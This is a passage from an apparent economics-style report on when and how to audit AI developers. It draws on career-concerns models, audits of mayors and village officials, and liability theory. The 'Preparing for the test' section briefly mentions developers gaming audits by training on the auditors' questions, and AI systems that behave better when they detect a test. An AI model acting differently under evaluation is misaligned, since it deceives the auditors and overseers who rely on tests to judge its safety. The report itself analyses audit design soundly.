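| Basic example | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Auditors measure only ability | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Noisier record (precision 1/4) | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.56, 0.11 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| More precise record (precision 4) | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.67 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Record and late audit pick up a quarter of development effort | 0.13, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.67 |
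| Developer discounts each stage by half (δ = 0.5) | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| Same discounting, plus an equal reward at release | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.42, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.33 |

The unchanged total in the basic example is a coincidence. If the record is noisy, the early audit raises total effort from 0.40 to 0.67. If the record is precise, the audit lowers the total from 1.60 to 1.50, because the developer already had good reasons to work and the audit mostly makes the record less important. Without discounting, an early audit that fully picks up development effort raises the total only when the record alone would produce a total below 1.

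The early audit gets more development effort than the late one in only two rows. In one of them, findings after release reflect development effort poorly, and the early audit raises development effort from 0.13 to 0.42 and also raises the total. Such a weak link between findings and effort seems realistic for the worst risks. A model might be able to help someone build a weapon without anyone asking it to for years, so a clean record is weak evidence that the developer dealt with the problem. Other companies may also have modified the model, or later patches may hide what the original training did.

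The other row combines discounting with a reward at release. With discounting alone, the early audit reduces total effort from 0.38 to 0.33, because an impatient developer cares little about an audit score that brings no reward until the end. But suppose the developer also gets a reward at release equal to the audience's current estimate of its ability, perhaps because it raises money or signs customers at every launch. An early audit lets the developer influence that estimate, and development effort more than triples. Holmstrom similarly argued that reputation in general works better when learning is fast, because the rewards for effort then arrive sooner.

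All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the late auditors' mistakes are independent of the noise in the record. If the auditors mostly read the same incident reports as everyone else, a late audit adds less than the table shows.

Auditors could also get more effort by publishing less. Suppose they keep the early score secret and, at the end, publish a single rating that weights the early score 1/4 and the record 3/4. The developer then chooses efforts of 0.62 and 0.46, for a total of 1.08, compared with 1 when both scores are published. An audience that sees the two scores separately weights them equally because they are equally informative about ability. The single rating gives more weight to the record, which operating effort can still improve.

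*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) solves the general problem of designing a rating that maximises effort in the standard career-concerns framework. The best rating is a linear combination of past observations of different types and ages. However, this blending leaves customers less informed about which developers are competent, and it requires auditors to withhold findings while people use the model, which is probably too harmful for safety audits.

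### When the developer finds out about the audit

All of this assumes that the developer knows about the audit when it chooses its effort. Suppose instead that a regulator announces an early audit only after development is finished. The developer expected the audience to see only the record, so it chose a development effort of 1/2, and the audit comes too late to change that. But the audience still learns about the developer's ability, so operating effort drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

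A regulator that cares only about effort would be tempted to announce an early audit, wait for the developer to put in development effort of 2/3, and then cancel the audit. Without an audit score, the audience would pay more attention to the developer's record, so operating effort would rise back to 1/2, bringing the total to 7/6. This would work only once, because developers would then stop believing announcements and development effort would return to 1/2.

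Economists who study ratings usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2026) assumes that an organisation commits publicly to its rating system before anyone chooses how hard to work, and suggests that formal personnel rules can make the commitment credible. For AI audits, a law with fixed dates is a more credible commitment than a regulator's promise.

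If the auditors test the model before release but publish their score a year later, the developer still chooses 2/3 and 1/3 in the basic example, because its reward depends only on what the audience knows at the end. To motivate a given piece of work through reputation, a regulator has to announce the audit before the work, have auditors examine the work afterwards, and publish the findings before the audience rewards the developer.

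Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028 at the earliest. The law could therefore already affect work in 2026 and 2027, if auditors can still see the effects of that work in 2028. The White House accord can motivate companies through reputation only if they publish their auditors' reports.

### Audits of competing developers

Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same methods, so an audit of one company probably reveals something about the others. Yildirim studies several agents whose abilities are correlated. A colleague's good result suggests that the whole group is talented, which improves everyone's reputation. But it also gives the audience another explanation for an agent's own good result, which weakens the agent's reason to work.

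For a developer, a rival's result is a kind of ability audit, since it carries information about the developer's ability but the developer's own effort can't improve it. Suppose two developers' abilities have a correlation of ρ and the audience sees both results. Each developer then has an incentive of (2 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²), which is 1/2 if their abilities are unrelated, 0.40 if the correlation is 0.8, and 1/3, the same as with an ability audit, if their abilities are identical.

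Yildirim finds that regulators would get at least as much effort by showing each agent's audience only that agent's rating as by showing everyone all the ratings. Such separation is realistic for workers in separate industries, but AI developers share most of their audience. When everyone can see all the ratings, Yildirim shows that full disclosure produces the most effort if the agents find effort about equally hard. The same is true with a single agent. Withholding some information can help if effort is much harder for some agents than others, because it concentrates incentives on those who find it easiest.

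The agents prefer public ratings. Their average reputation is the same under any rating system, because the audience subtracts the effort it expects, so they prefer the one that requires the least effort. By the same logic, developers in this model would prefer an audit of their general competence to a test of their latest AI system.

### When effort and ability multiply

The results so far depend on the assumption that effort and ability add together, which is questionable for safety work. An extra month of testing probably achieves very little at a company whose staff don't know what to test for, and more at one whose staff do.

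Suppose instead that the result is effort multiplied by ability, plus noise, and that the audience initially expects an ability of 3. If the audience expects no effort, it treats the result as pure noise. The developer then can't improve its reputation by working, so it doesn't work, as the audience expected. But if the audience expects an effort of 1.41, the result is informative about ability, and the developer wants to exert exactly that much effort. Both outcomes are stable because nobody has a reason to act differently. Even a perfectly timed audit of the work might therefore fail to raise effort if everyone expects the developer to make none.

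*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* studies how an employer can rule out the bad outcome. In its numerical example, half of all workers have high ability. If a worker shirks, the project succeeds 10 percent of the time, whatever the worker's ability. If the worker makes an effort, it succeeds 80 percent of the time for a high-ability worker and 40 percent for a low-ability one. When the market expects effort, a success raises its estimate of the chance that the worker has high ability from one half to two thirds, and a failure lowers it to one quarter. When the market expects shirking, neither result changes the estimate.

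On the paper's scale, a success bonus of 0.58 is enough to make the worker try if the market expects effort, but it takes a bonus of 1 if the market expects shirking. The cheapest way to guarantee effort is to offer workers different bonuses between these two amounts and hide from the market who got which. Workers with high bonuses will try whatever the market expects, so the market has to expect some effort. That makes results informative, which gives workers with lower bonuses a reputational reason to try too.

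A legal minimum of safety work could have the same effect on AI developers. In the example with an average ability of 3, suppose the law requires every developer to put in an effort of at least 0.1. If the audience expects only that minimum, results become slightly informative, and the developer wants to put in 0.30. The audience would then expect more than the minimum, which makes more effort worthwhile, and so on until effort reaches 1.41, so the outcome with almost no effort no longer exists. The law must be able to enforce 0.1, which is hard when outsiders can't see effort, but much easier than enforcing 1.41.

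The timing of an ability audit also starts to matter. If the audit comes after the work, the developer chooses an effort of 1 in the better outcome, down from 1.41 without an audit. If it comes first, effort averages about 0.93 and depends on what the auditors find. Effort is 1.31 after a finding that raises the audience's estimate of the developer's ability by one standard deviation, and 0.54 after one that lowers it by as much. After a bad enough finding, the developer does no safety work.

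Rodina (2020), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, looked for general conditions under which more precise information about performance strengthens incentives, without assuming that performance is the sum of ability and effort. A key condition concerns how effort changes how much performance reveals about ability. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety work. It would help to know whether outsiders can tell good developers from bad ones more easily when all are trying hard, or whether enough effort makes even a mediocre developer's models look safe.

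## Field evidence on the timing of public audits

Nobody has run an experiment on when to audit AI developers. The closest evidence comes from audits of mayors and village officials, who spend public money in ways that voters can't easily observe. In several of these programmes, a lottery or an old schedule decided who faced an audit and when, so researchers could compare similar officials. Effort in these studies mostly means restraint, such as not padding invoices or hiring relatives.

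### Mayors in Puerto Rico

The Office of the Comptroller of Puerto Rico has published audits of the island's municipalities since 1953. It audits all 78 in an order it set in the 1950s and returns to each one every three to six years, so mayors can anticipate their audits. Mayoral elections are held every four years, so some reports come out shortly before an election and others after it.

Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audit reports came out before an election. In later audits, these municipalities were no less corrupt than the others, even though their mayors won re-election more often.

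*Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, a follow-up by Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023), covers 1987 to 2014 and has 470 observations, each of one municipality around one election. A report counts as timely if it came out in the two years before the election and untimely if it came out in the two years after. Timely reports contained 0.66 corrupt violations on average, 67 percent fewer than the 2.00 in untimely reports. Violations by the mayor or vice-mayor were lower by a similar proportion, at 0.24 compared with 0.80. The two groups had similar results in earlier audits.

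In both groups, the audit came after the conduct it measured, and the audience was the voters. Mayors with untimely reports faced the same auditors and courts, so fear of prosecution can't easily explain the gap. The main difference was whether voters had the findings when they next voted on the mayor. This is good evidence for the reputation model, in which findings give nobody a reason to work if they arrive after the audience has decided whom to reward.

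Safe seats point the same way. Where one party had won at least three elections in a row, a timely audit reduced violations by the mayor or vice-mayor by only about half as much as elsewhere. A prosecutor is just as dangerous to a mayor in a safe seat, but the voters are less so. (For all violations together, the reduction was 28 percent smaller in safe seats, and the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.)

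Timely audits covered longer periods and produced more reports, which may bias the comparison. The study measures violations per report, so extra reports could lower the figure even if the number of violations stayed the same. The researchers adjust for the number of reports and argue that the longer periods and extra reports would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Conduct in the next term can be used to test the opposite order, in which the audit comes first. In the reputation model, voters who have learned more about a mayor's ability give less weight to what the mayor does next, so a timely report should reduce later effort. The follow-up's estimates lean towards more corruption in the next term but are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

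This is a weak test, though, because an untimely report also comes out before the next election. Voters in both groups have had a report to read by then, so the model predicts little difference between the groups. A better test would compare audited municipalities with some that had no report, but Puerto Rico eventually audits every municipality.

The 2016 article concludes that audits help voters select "responsive but corruptible" politicians, meaning mayors who behave well only when voters are about to learn how they have behaved. The evidence on re-election is weaker than the evidence on corruption, since the follow-up's estimate is positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If developers are like these mayors, a favorable audit of one model is weak evidence of how hard the company will work on the safety of the next.

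### Road builders in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment on over 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government normally audited 4 percent of such projects. In about half of the villages, officials learned before they spent the money that their project was certain to be audited. Auditors then examined the spending and read out their findings at open village meetings, so the officials' neighbours heard them as well as the government.

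Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with engineers' estimates of what the road should have cost. The certain audit reduced the missing share from 27.7 percent to 19.2 percent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The share fell by almost a third even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Still, almost a fifth of the money went missing from projects whose managers knew they would be audited.

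Because Olken assigned the audits at random, the result can't come from honest villages volunteering to be audited. It shows that an announced audit changes conduct, as the model predicts for an audit that can detect effort. It doesn't show why officials changed their conduct. They may have feared punishment or embarrassment in front of the village.

Olken also invited more villagers to take part in monitoring, but this had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that participation greatly reduced missing money, but only in villages without a government audit. They argue that credible official monitoring can discourage citizens from doing their own.

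An official pre-deployment audit could similarly lead independent researchers and journalists to look less closely at an AI model after release. The public record of the model's failures would then become noisier, which would weaken the incentive for operating effort. The Indonesian result gives some reason to take this risk seriously, although professional chatbot testers may be harder to discourage than villagers attending a meeting.

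### Mayors in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing their spending of federal money. It sent the results to the municipality, prosecutors and the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared mayors with the same level of reported corruption who were audited before and after the 2004 election. The sample was 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*.

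This study measured how voters reacted to mayors' past conduct. It therefore tests only one step of the reputation model, from a public finding to a reward or punishment. In an early draft, Ferraz and Finan (2007) reported that the audits reduced mayors' chances of re-election by about 20 percent, and by more where a local radio station could spread the news. But in the published article, they found no significant difference on average in re-election rates between mayors audited before the election and those audited after it. The effect depended on how much corruption the auditors revealed.

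Holmstrom's model predicts this pattern. If voters have roughly the right idea of how corrupt mayors are, an audit shouldn't change their opinion on average. It should hurt mayors who turn out to be more corrupt than expected and help those who turn out to be less corrupt.

Bad news therefore matters little to voters who already expected it. Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by telling voters in Mexico about mayors' misuse of funds shortly before municipal elections. Voters did little to punish mayors they already believed to be corrupt. Similarly, a damning audit might do little harm to an AI developer that everyone already considers careless, and so give it little reason to avoid one.

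Comparing mayors who could and couldn't run again shows the incentive to work more directly. Brazilian mayors can't serve a third consecutive term, so second-term mayors can't seek immediate re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits from before the 2004 election and found that the prospect of re-election lowered corruption by 9 percentage points in municipalities without local media. Where there were local media or public prosecutors, first-term and second-term mayors behaved much the same.

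A simple reputation story doesn't easily explain this, since voters are more likely to hear about an audit where there is a local press. One explanation is that journalists and prosecutors restrain all mayors, including those who will never run again, so the prospect of an election adds little further restraint. If so, reputation with voters would matter most where little else keeps a mayor honest.

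### After an audit in Brazil

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied how a past audit affects later conduct. Because the lottery could pick the same municipality again, they could compare places that had already been audited with places that hadn't. Their data cover 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely.

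If reputation were the only influence, corruption would be expected to rise after an audit. The 8 percent reduction could have come from voters replacing corrupt mayors with better ones, from mayors worrying more about re-election, or from mayors worrying more about consequences unrelated to elections. To separate these explanations, Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data. They attribute most of the reduction to mayors perceiving a greater threat of non-electoral consequences.

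Those consequences include legal penalties, and the rise in legal actions suggests that the threat was real. However, a disgraced mayor may also struggle to find a job outside politics, which is a reputational harm that voters don't impose. The study therefore shows that electoral reputation played a minor part, but it doesn't separate the effect of the law from that of reputation in general.

It also points to an effect that the career-concerns model leaves out, which is that agents can learn about enforcement from being audited. The model assumes that the agent knows from the start how the system works, but a real mayor may not believe that auditors will look closely or that courts will act until it happens. An audit can therefore increase the mayor's later effort, even while it gives the audience information about the mayor. A developer's first serious audit may have this effect too, but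 only if it can lead to unpleasant consequences for the developer.

### Predictions and results

| Comparison | What reputation alone predicts | Result | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico: report before or after the election | Less corruption if before | Much less corruption | Few, since auditors and courts were the same |
| Puerto Rico: the following term | Little difference, since both groups have had a report | No clear difference | Changes in who holds office |
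| Indonesia: certain audit or unlikely audit | Less theft if certain | Less theft | Fear of punishment |
| Brazil: findings before or after the election | Clean mayors gain, corrupt mayors lose | Effect depends on the findings | Prosecutors also received the results |
| Brazil: past audit or none | More corruption after an audit | Slightly less corruption | Fear of legal action; better mayors |

The studies fit the model's predictions about effort before an audit. They neither support nor refute its prediction that an audit reduces later effort. In Brazil, concern for reputation may have pushed mayors towards more corruption but been outweighed by the fear of prosecution. None of the studies includes an audit that revealed only ability, so they don't test the claim that such audits reduce effort.

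The effect sizes are hard to compare because each study measures corruption differently. Even so, among those who expected an audit that mattered to them, mayors reduced corruption by roughly two thirds and road builders by roughly one third, whereas a past audit in Brazil reduced it by 8 percent. This suggests that expecting an audit reduces corruption more than having been audited in the past.

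### Audits of the neighbours

The 2023 follow-up on Puerto Rico also examined how audits of neighbouring municipalities affect a mayor's conduct. When two thirds of the neighbours had timely audits, which is about the typical share, violations by the mayor and vice-mayor were 0.27 per report (34 percent) higher than when none did. This would cancel almost half of the 0.56 reduction from a timely audit at home. Violations overall rose by 10 percent, with a wide margin of error.

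Bobonis and colleagues attribute this to mayors' concern for what other mayors think of them. About 64 percent of the audits found at least one corrupt violation, so an honest mayor stands out. When audits make neighbouring mayors more honest, honest mayors are admired less, and some stop being honest. By the same reasoning, in a place where most mayors were honest, more honesty among neighbours would make a mayor more honest too, because corruption would become more shameful as it became rarer.

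The career-concerns model offers another explanation, but it does not fit the study's finding that the increase was largest among long-serving mayors, at 51 percent. In the model, if neighbouring mayors have similar abilities, voters learn something about their own mayor from an audit next door, which weakens the mayor's incentive to work, as in Yildirim's analysis of several agents. This effect should be strongest for first-term mayors, since voters know least about them. Bobonis and colleagues use a similar argument to reject the idea that voters were grading mayors against their neighbours.

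They also reject the possibility that corrupt deals moved to places without an audit. They tested whether the increase was larger when the neighbouring mayor belonged to the same party and found no significant difference. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that some deals moved.

A new version of the study, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2025), still finds that audits reduce corruption where they take place but that social spillovers make them less effective overall. The spillover finding may not hold for newer programmes. The 2023 version cites Avis and colleagues among researchers who found that recently introduced audits improved conduct nearby, perhaps because other officials learned that auditors were serious.

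AI developers also watch one another, and their researchers care what researchers elsewhere think. Whether auditing one company would make its rivals more careful may therefore depend on whether careful work is already normal in the industry. This extrapolates a long way from evidence about mayors, and the spillover estimates are much less precise than the estimate of an audit's direct effect.

### From mayors to firms

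The result most likely to carry over to AI developers is that people work harder on something hidden when they know that others will examine it before deciding their future. The Puerto Rican and Indonesian studies both support this in very different settings, and it doesn't seem specific to politicians.

It is harder to say exactly when to publish. Voters all act on one date, and a report that misses an election may not matter for another four years. A developer's customers can leave in any month and its investors can sell on any day, so a report published after a launch can still do the developer a lot of harm. Missing the launch date is therefore probably less serious than missing an election. The closest equivalents to an election are rare events such as a large funding round, a stock-market listing or a major government contract.

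Theft is also easier to audit than safety. An engineer can estimate how much gravel a road needed and how much money is missing, but there is no agreed measure of how much danger remains in an AI model. A road builder can simply steal less, while a developer that wants a safer model may not know how to make one. These studies therefore probably overstate how much an AI audit of the same length would change conduct.

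A company also contains many people with different reasons to care about its reputation. The Brazilian lottery offers some evidence on this, because the same audits covered the mayors' staff. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found that the only short-run improvement among bureaucrats was in management practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities.

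*Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption*, which follows the careers of 1.1 million municipal cabinet members over 15 years of audits, is more encouraging. Audits ended some of these careers early, but the extra dismissals happened mostly under mayors who were legally barred from running again. Electoral pressure on mayors therefore doesn't seem to have reached their staff. An AI executive who fears a bad audit might likewise fail to change what engineers do, especially if the engineers' pay depends on shipping models quickly.

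Finally, all of these auditors worked for governments, whereas AI developers mostly choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, that arrangement led factory auditors to under-report pollution.

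## Pass marks, release decisions and what the developer learns from an audit

In the basic model, each extra point of reputation raises a developer's reward by the same amount, whether the developer is weak or strong. But many real rewards depend on whether the developer reaches a pass mark. A hospital may buy only from developers that meet its minimum standard, and a regulator may allow a release or forbid it. The developer then learns from an early audit how close it is to the pass mark, which can change how hard it works afterwards.

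### Working towards a pass mark

Hansen's *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns* adds a pass mark to Holmstrom's model. An employer sees two results from a worker, one after the other, and promotes the worker if its final estimate of the worker's ability reaches a fixed threshold, with no extra reward for a near miss. The employer decides in advance how much it will tell the worker about the first result before the worker chooses how much effort to put into the second.

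If the worker learns the first result exactly, second-period effort satisfies

marginal cost of effort = W · (w/s) · φ((k − m)/s)

Here W is the value of promotion, k is the pass mark and m is the employer's estimate of ability after the first result. The second result has weight w in the final estimate, s measures how far that estimate could still move, and φ is the bell curve. Effort peaks when m equals k and falls as m moves away from k in either direction, because a worker whose estimate is far from the pass mark can hardly change the outcome.

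For a developer, the first result could be a pre-deployment audit score and the second the model's record in use. Suppose a customer will sign a contract worth 2 if it ends up rating the developer's ability at 10 or more. It starts with an estimate of exactly 10, and the other numbers are those of the basic example. Hansen's formula then gives these illustrative figures:

| Customer's estimate after the audit | Operating effort if the developer knows its score |
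|---|---|
| 9 | 0.03 |
| 9.5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.03 |

A developer that doesn't know its score chooses an effort of 0.33 in every row. A developer that knows its score also averages 0.33 across all possible scores, but its effort varies with the score. This variation raises the average cost of effort from 0.053 to 0.080. Feedback leaves average effort unchanged here because the cost of effort rises with its square. Hansen notes that feedback lowers average later effort if marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, and raises it if marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate.

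Uneven effort may matter more for safety than the average level of effort. A developer that has passed comfortably almost stops monitoring its AI model, and so does one that has no chance of passing. In the linear model, the score did not affect later effort.

Feedback also changes effort before the audit, through what Hansen calls a ratchet effect. When the customer judges the operating record, it subtracts the effort it expected, so the developer wants the customer to expect very little. The customer expects the most effort from developers that score close to the mark, so a developer can gain by scoring further from it. This gives a developer that is likely to score above the mark a reason to work harder, and one that is likely to score below it a reason to hold back.

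In the example, if the customer's initial estimate is 11, development effort rises from 0.15 to 0.18 when the developer expects to learn its score. If the estimate is 9, effort falls from 0.15 to 0.12. At 10, the two tendencies cancel out, so effort doesn't change.

Hansen then looks for the disclosure policy that maximises the value of effort minus its cost, assuming that early effort would otherwise be too low. Under the best policy, workers learn their result only if they are moderately above the mark. Everyone else is grouped together, whether they are failing, barely passing or outstanding. Telling workers they are below the mark is bad in both periods, because it discourages early effort and makes later effort uneven. Telling them they are just above the mark or far above it adds little to early effort and makes later effort vary a lot.

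If the employer can only tell the worker everything or nothing, telling nothing is better when effort is costly, when the prize is large enough to bring early effort close to the efficient level, or when results reveal a lot about ability. Telling everything is better when the worker will very probably pass. In the example, where each unit of effort is worth 1, telling the developer its score loses 0.027 compared with silence if the developer starts level with the pass mark, and gains a negligible 0.002 if it starts one unit above.

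This policy would be hard to apply to AI. The developer can read any published score, and it would be wrong for an auditor to hide a dangerous flaw from the only people able to fix it. Hansen's employer must also stick to its policy, although it would always like to tell the worker that the promotion could go either way. Developers would soon ignore feedback from an auditor with the same temptation.

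### Publishing a grade or only a pass

An auditor may publish only whether the developer passed, even when the audience's rewards don't jump. Dewatripont and colleagues give an example in which publishing only pass or fail makes people work harder. A student has a talent of 0, 1 or 5, with equal probability, and can add 1 to their grade by working. Employers reward the student according to the talent they infer, and working is as bad for the student as losing between 1/3 and 2/3 of a unit of reward.

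Suppose employers see the grade and expect no work. Working then helps only a student with a talent of 0, whom employers mistake for one with a talent of 1. Since students don't know their talent, the expected gain is 1/3, which is less than the cost. (Grades of 2 and 6 would come as a surprise, and the example assumes that they impress nobody.)

Now suppose employers see only whether the grade was at least 1. If every student works, everyone passes, and employers value a pass at 2, the average talent. A student who slacks off has a one in three chance of failing and losing that 2. The expected loss is 2/3, so it is better to work. Showing employers only a pass motivates students here because employers then value mediocre students who pass as highly as brilliant ones.

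The example relies on large gaps between talents. Dewatripont and colleagues show that full grades motivate more than pass or fail when ability and luck follow distributions with a single peak and thin tails, such as the normal. In an illustrative calculation based on the basic example, publishing only a pass or fail lowers effort from 0.50 to 0.32 if half of developers pass, and to 0.06 if 98 percent do. An audit that checks developers against their own modest promises could easily have a pass rate that high.

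### Blocking a release

An authority that can block or delay a release gives the developer a more direct incentive than reputation does. A three-month delay loses sales and lets rivals catch up, even if nobody thinks any worse of the developer. The incentive to work equals the loss from a delay multiplied by how much one more unit of effort reduces the chance of a delay. This incentive doesn't fade as the audience learns about the developer's ability, so it also works on established companies whose reputations barely change. The authority can also reward documented hours of safety work, which reputation can't do in Holmstrom's model. However, the threat of a delay motivates effort only during development, so after the launch the authority needs another power, such as fines or a recall.

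Economists have long compared safety rules that apply before any harm with liability after it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four things that matter in choosing between them: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it does, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

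A developer usually knows its model better than any regulator does, which favours liability. For the worst risks, there is a stronger case for rules before release, because a developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion even if it causes $100 billion of harm, and victims may struggle to prove which model contributed to an attack.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, which weakens regulation, and that companies may escape suit or be unable to pay, which weakens liability. Under these assumptions, neither regulation nor liability controls risk properly alone, and using both is generally better.

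Unpredictable courts may be another reason to use both, according to Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. In their model, a company pays for an accident only if a court decides afterwards that it took too little care, and it doesn't know in advance where the court will draw the line. It chooses its level of care x to minimise

C(x) + R(x)·A(x)

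where C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm and R is the probability that the court finds x too low. If the company is fairly sure where the line is, a little extra care sharply reduces R, and it takes more care than is socially best. If the line could be almost anywhere, extra care barely affects R. The company then mostly considers the harm it expects to pay for, which is only part of the total, and takes too little care.

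Kolstad and colleagues contrast car accidents, where the law is settled, with genetic engineering, which was new when they wrote. AI is surely closer to genetic engineering. In their model, setting a minimum standard of care before any accident always raises care, so it helps when companies would otherwise take too little and does harm when they would already take too much. When it helps, the best minimum is lower than the level of care that is best for society, because the threat of liability pushes companies above the minimum.

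Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, points out that this doesn't explain why anyone would keep liability, since in the same model a regulator could require the best level of care. He also finds that Shavell's case for using both tools depends on courts setting damages too low. If courts raise damages to make up for the companies that escape suit, and all companies are equally rich, using one tool alone is always at least as good as using both.

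But combining a minimum standard with liability can help when companies differ in wealth. Poor companies have too little to lose for liability to work, so they take care only because of the standard, while liability makes rich companies take extra care where they could do more harm. Schmitz also concludes that the standard should be lower in this case than it would be without liability. The combination seems to suit AI, where a start-up and a company worth over a trillion dollars may release models with similar risks. However, even the largest developer could not pay for the very worst harms, so liability has the same weakness there as it does with poor companies.

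For direct penalties, then, there is a reasonable case for combining a check before release, which sets a minimum standard of care, with liability afterwards, which rewards care above that minimum. But a strict release test combined with clear and heavy liability could produce too much care and keep useful models off the market for little gain in safety.

### Finding out what to fix

An early audit can also make later work more productive by showing the developer what to fix. The linear model, in which the audit cuts operating effort from 1/2 to 1/3, does not include this effect.

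Suppose the findings make each unit of operating effort g times as productive. In an illustrative calculation, the developer then chooses an operating effort of g/3, which improves the model by g²/3. Without the early audit, effort and improvement are both 1/2. The audit therefore leads to more improvement after release if the findings raise productivity by more than about 22 percent (g above 1.22). Effort is higher only if g is above 1.5, so between these two values the developer could work less and still end up with a safer model.

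In *To Each Their Own*, Lim (2026) compared information that arrives before the work with information that arrives after it, though the information was much less useful than an audit. Lim recruited 693 online workers in February 2025 to find missing numbers in sequences. They earned $4 plus one cent per correct answer. Everyone worked for up to five minutes, then did the task again. Before the second round, Lim asked how much they would pay to learn, or to avoid learning, the average score of 100 earlier workers.

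Lim then assigned most of them at random. One group saw the average before the second round, another knew that it would see the average afterwards, and a control group never saw it. (A tenth of workers had a chance to get the option they had bid for, and the analysis of effort leaves them out.)

Workers who saw the average first solved 1.26 more sequences than the control group, or 4.9 percent, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Those who expected to see it afterwards solved 0.98 more than the control group, or 3.8 percent, which is not statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), so the experiment provides no clear evidence that timing mattered on average.

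Lim sorted workers by their bids and found large differences between them. About 32 percent were indifferent to the information, and 15 percent would pay to avoid seeing it before the task, often because they found it stressful or distracting. Neither group worked harder because of it. The remaining workers, who were competitive, wanted to learn, or had mixed motives, solved 10.3 percent more when they saw the average first. When they expected to see it afterwards instead, the gain was about half as large and not significant, but even in this group the difference between the two timings could be chance (p = 0.13).

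These results are weak evidence about learning, because another person's average score doesn't show anyone what they are doing wrong. In a survey at the end, 42 workers said they valued the information most at the extremes of performance, often to adjust their strategy. These workers solved about five more sequences whether they saw the average before or after the task, and information seen afterwards can't have improved their strategy. With so few workers, this result could easily be noise. None of the workers in the experiment had a later audience to impress, either. The experiment therefore tests how information affects motivation, and an audit report that names a specific flaw could have a much larger effect.

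### Preparing for the test

Developers that know when a test is coming can also prepare for it instead of making the model safer. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a tester facing this problem and mentions regulators' audits as an example. In the paper's model, the agent is either good or bad and, unlike Holmstrom's agent, knows which. The tester wants to approve good agents and reject bad ones, but a bad agent can imitate a good one at a cost.

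A test has two parts, and the tester can vary the strength of each. Good performance produces passes at a rate p, and bad performance produces failures at a rate f. A bad agent will not bother to imitate a good one as long as

p·(H − V) + f·(V − F) ≤ c

where H is the value of approval, F is the value of rejection, V is what the bad agent expects if it makes no effort, and c is the cost of imitation per unit of time. If the tester makes the test any stronger, bad agents start to imitate good ones and the results no longer tell them apart. Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget.

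In one example, H is 1, F is −1 and c is 1.6. If V is −0.5, the tester can look for failures at a rate of up to 3.2 or for passes at a rate of up to 1.07. A bad agent with poor prospects has little to lose from failing, so the tester can look for failures at a high rate without provoking imitation. When the agent's prospects are good, it has little to gain from passing, so the tester should look for passes instead.

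In equilibrium, the tester therefore either decides at once and risks a mistake, or tests long enough to classify every agent correctly. If it looks only for passes, good agents get their answer sooner and bad ones wait, but good agents have to wait if it looks only for failures.

By the same logic, a developer has good reason to prepare for a short, intense audit just before launch. The whole release depends on the audit, and the developer has to look careful for only a few weeks. Keeping up appearances through months of milder checks after release would take more effort.

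In this model, however, imitation benefits only the agent. If a developer "imitates" a careful one by actually removing dangerous abilities from its AI system, the public gets what it wanted from the audit. The objection applies to preparation that improves only the score, such as training the system on the auditors' questions or tidying up the paperwork. Auditors can reduce this kind of preparation by announcing the date but not the questions. A related problem is a system that behaves better when it detects signs of a test, which can happen even if its developer has prepared nothing.

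Cetemen and Dilmé also find that a tester that can commit to a policy, if it tests at all, keeps the test at the same strength throughout, even when it is nearly certain about the agent. A tester that can't commit weakens the test as it waits for a result, and may not start testing at all if its first impression is strong enough. The yearly audits in Illinois provide some of this commitment, because they continue however trustworthy a developer seems.

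## Whether a public flag after release discourages experimentation

A developer can make its models safer by working harder with methods it already understands, or by trying something new that might fail. A lasting registry flag could encourage harder work while discouraging experimentation. No AI registry issues such flags yet, so the evidence comes from economic models and other professions.

A flag could affect whether a developer tries a new safety method, such as an untested way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, instead of the standard one. It could also affect whether the developer releases a novel model or a small update, and whether it searches its own released model for faults. The public wants more searching and at least some new methods. It may well want fewer novel releases, so making developers hesitate before a novel release isn't obviously bad.

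### Why a fair test leaves expected reputation unchanged

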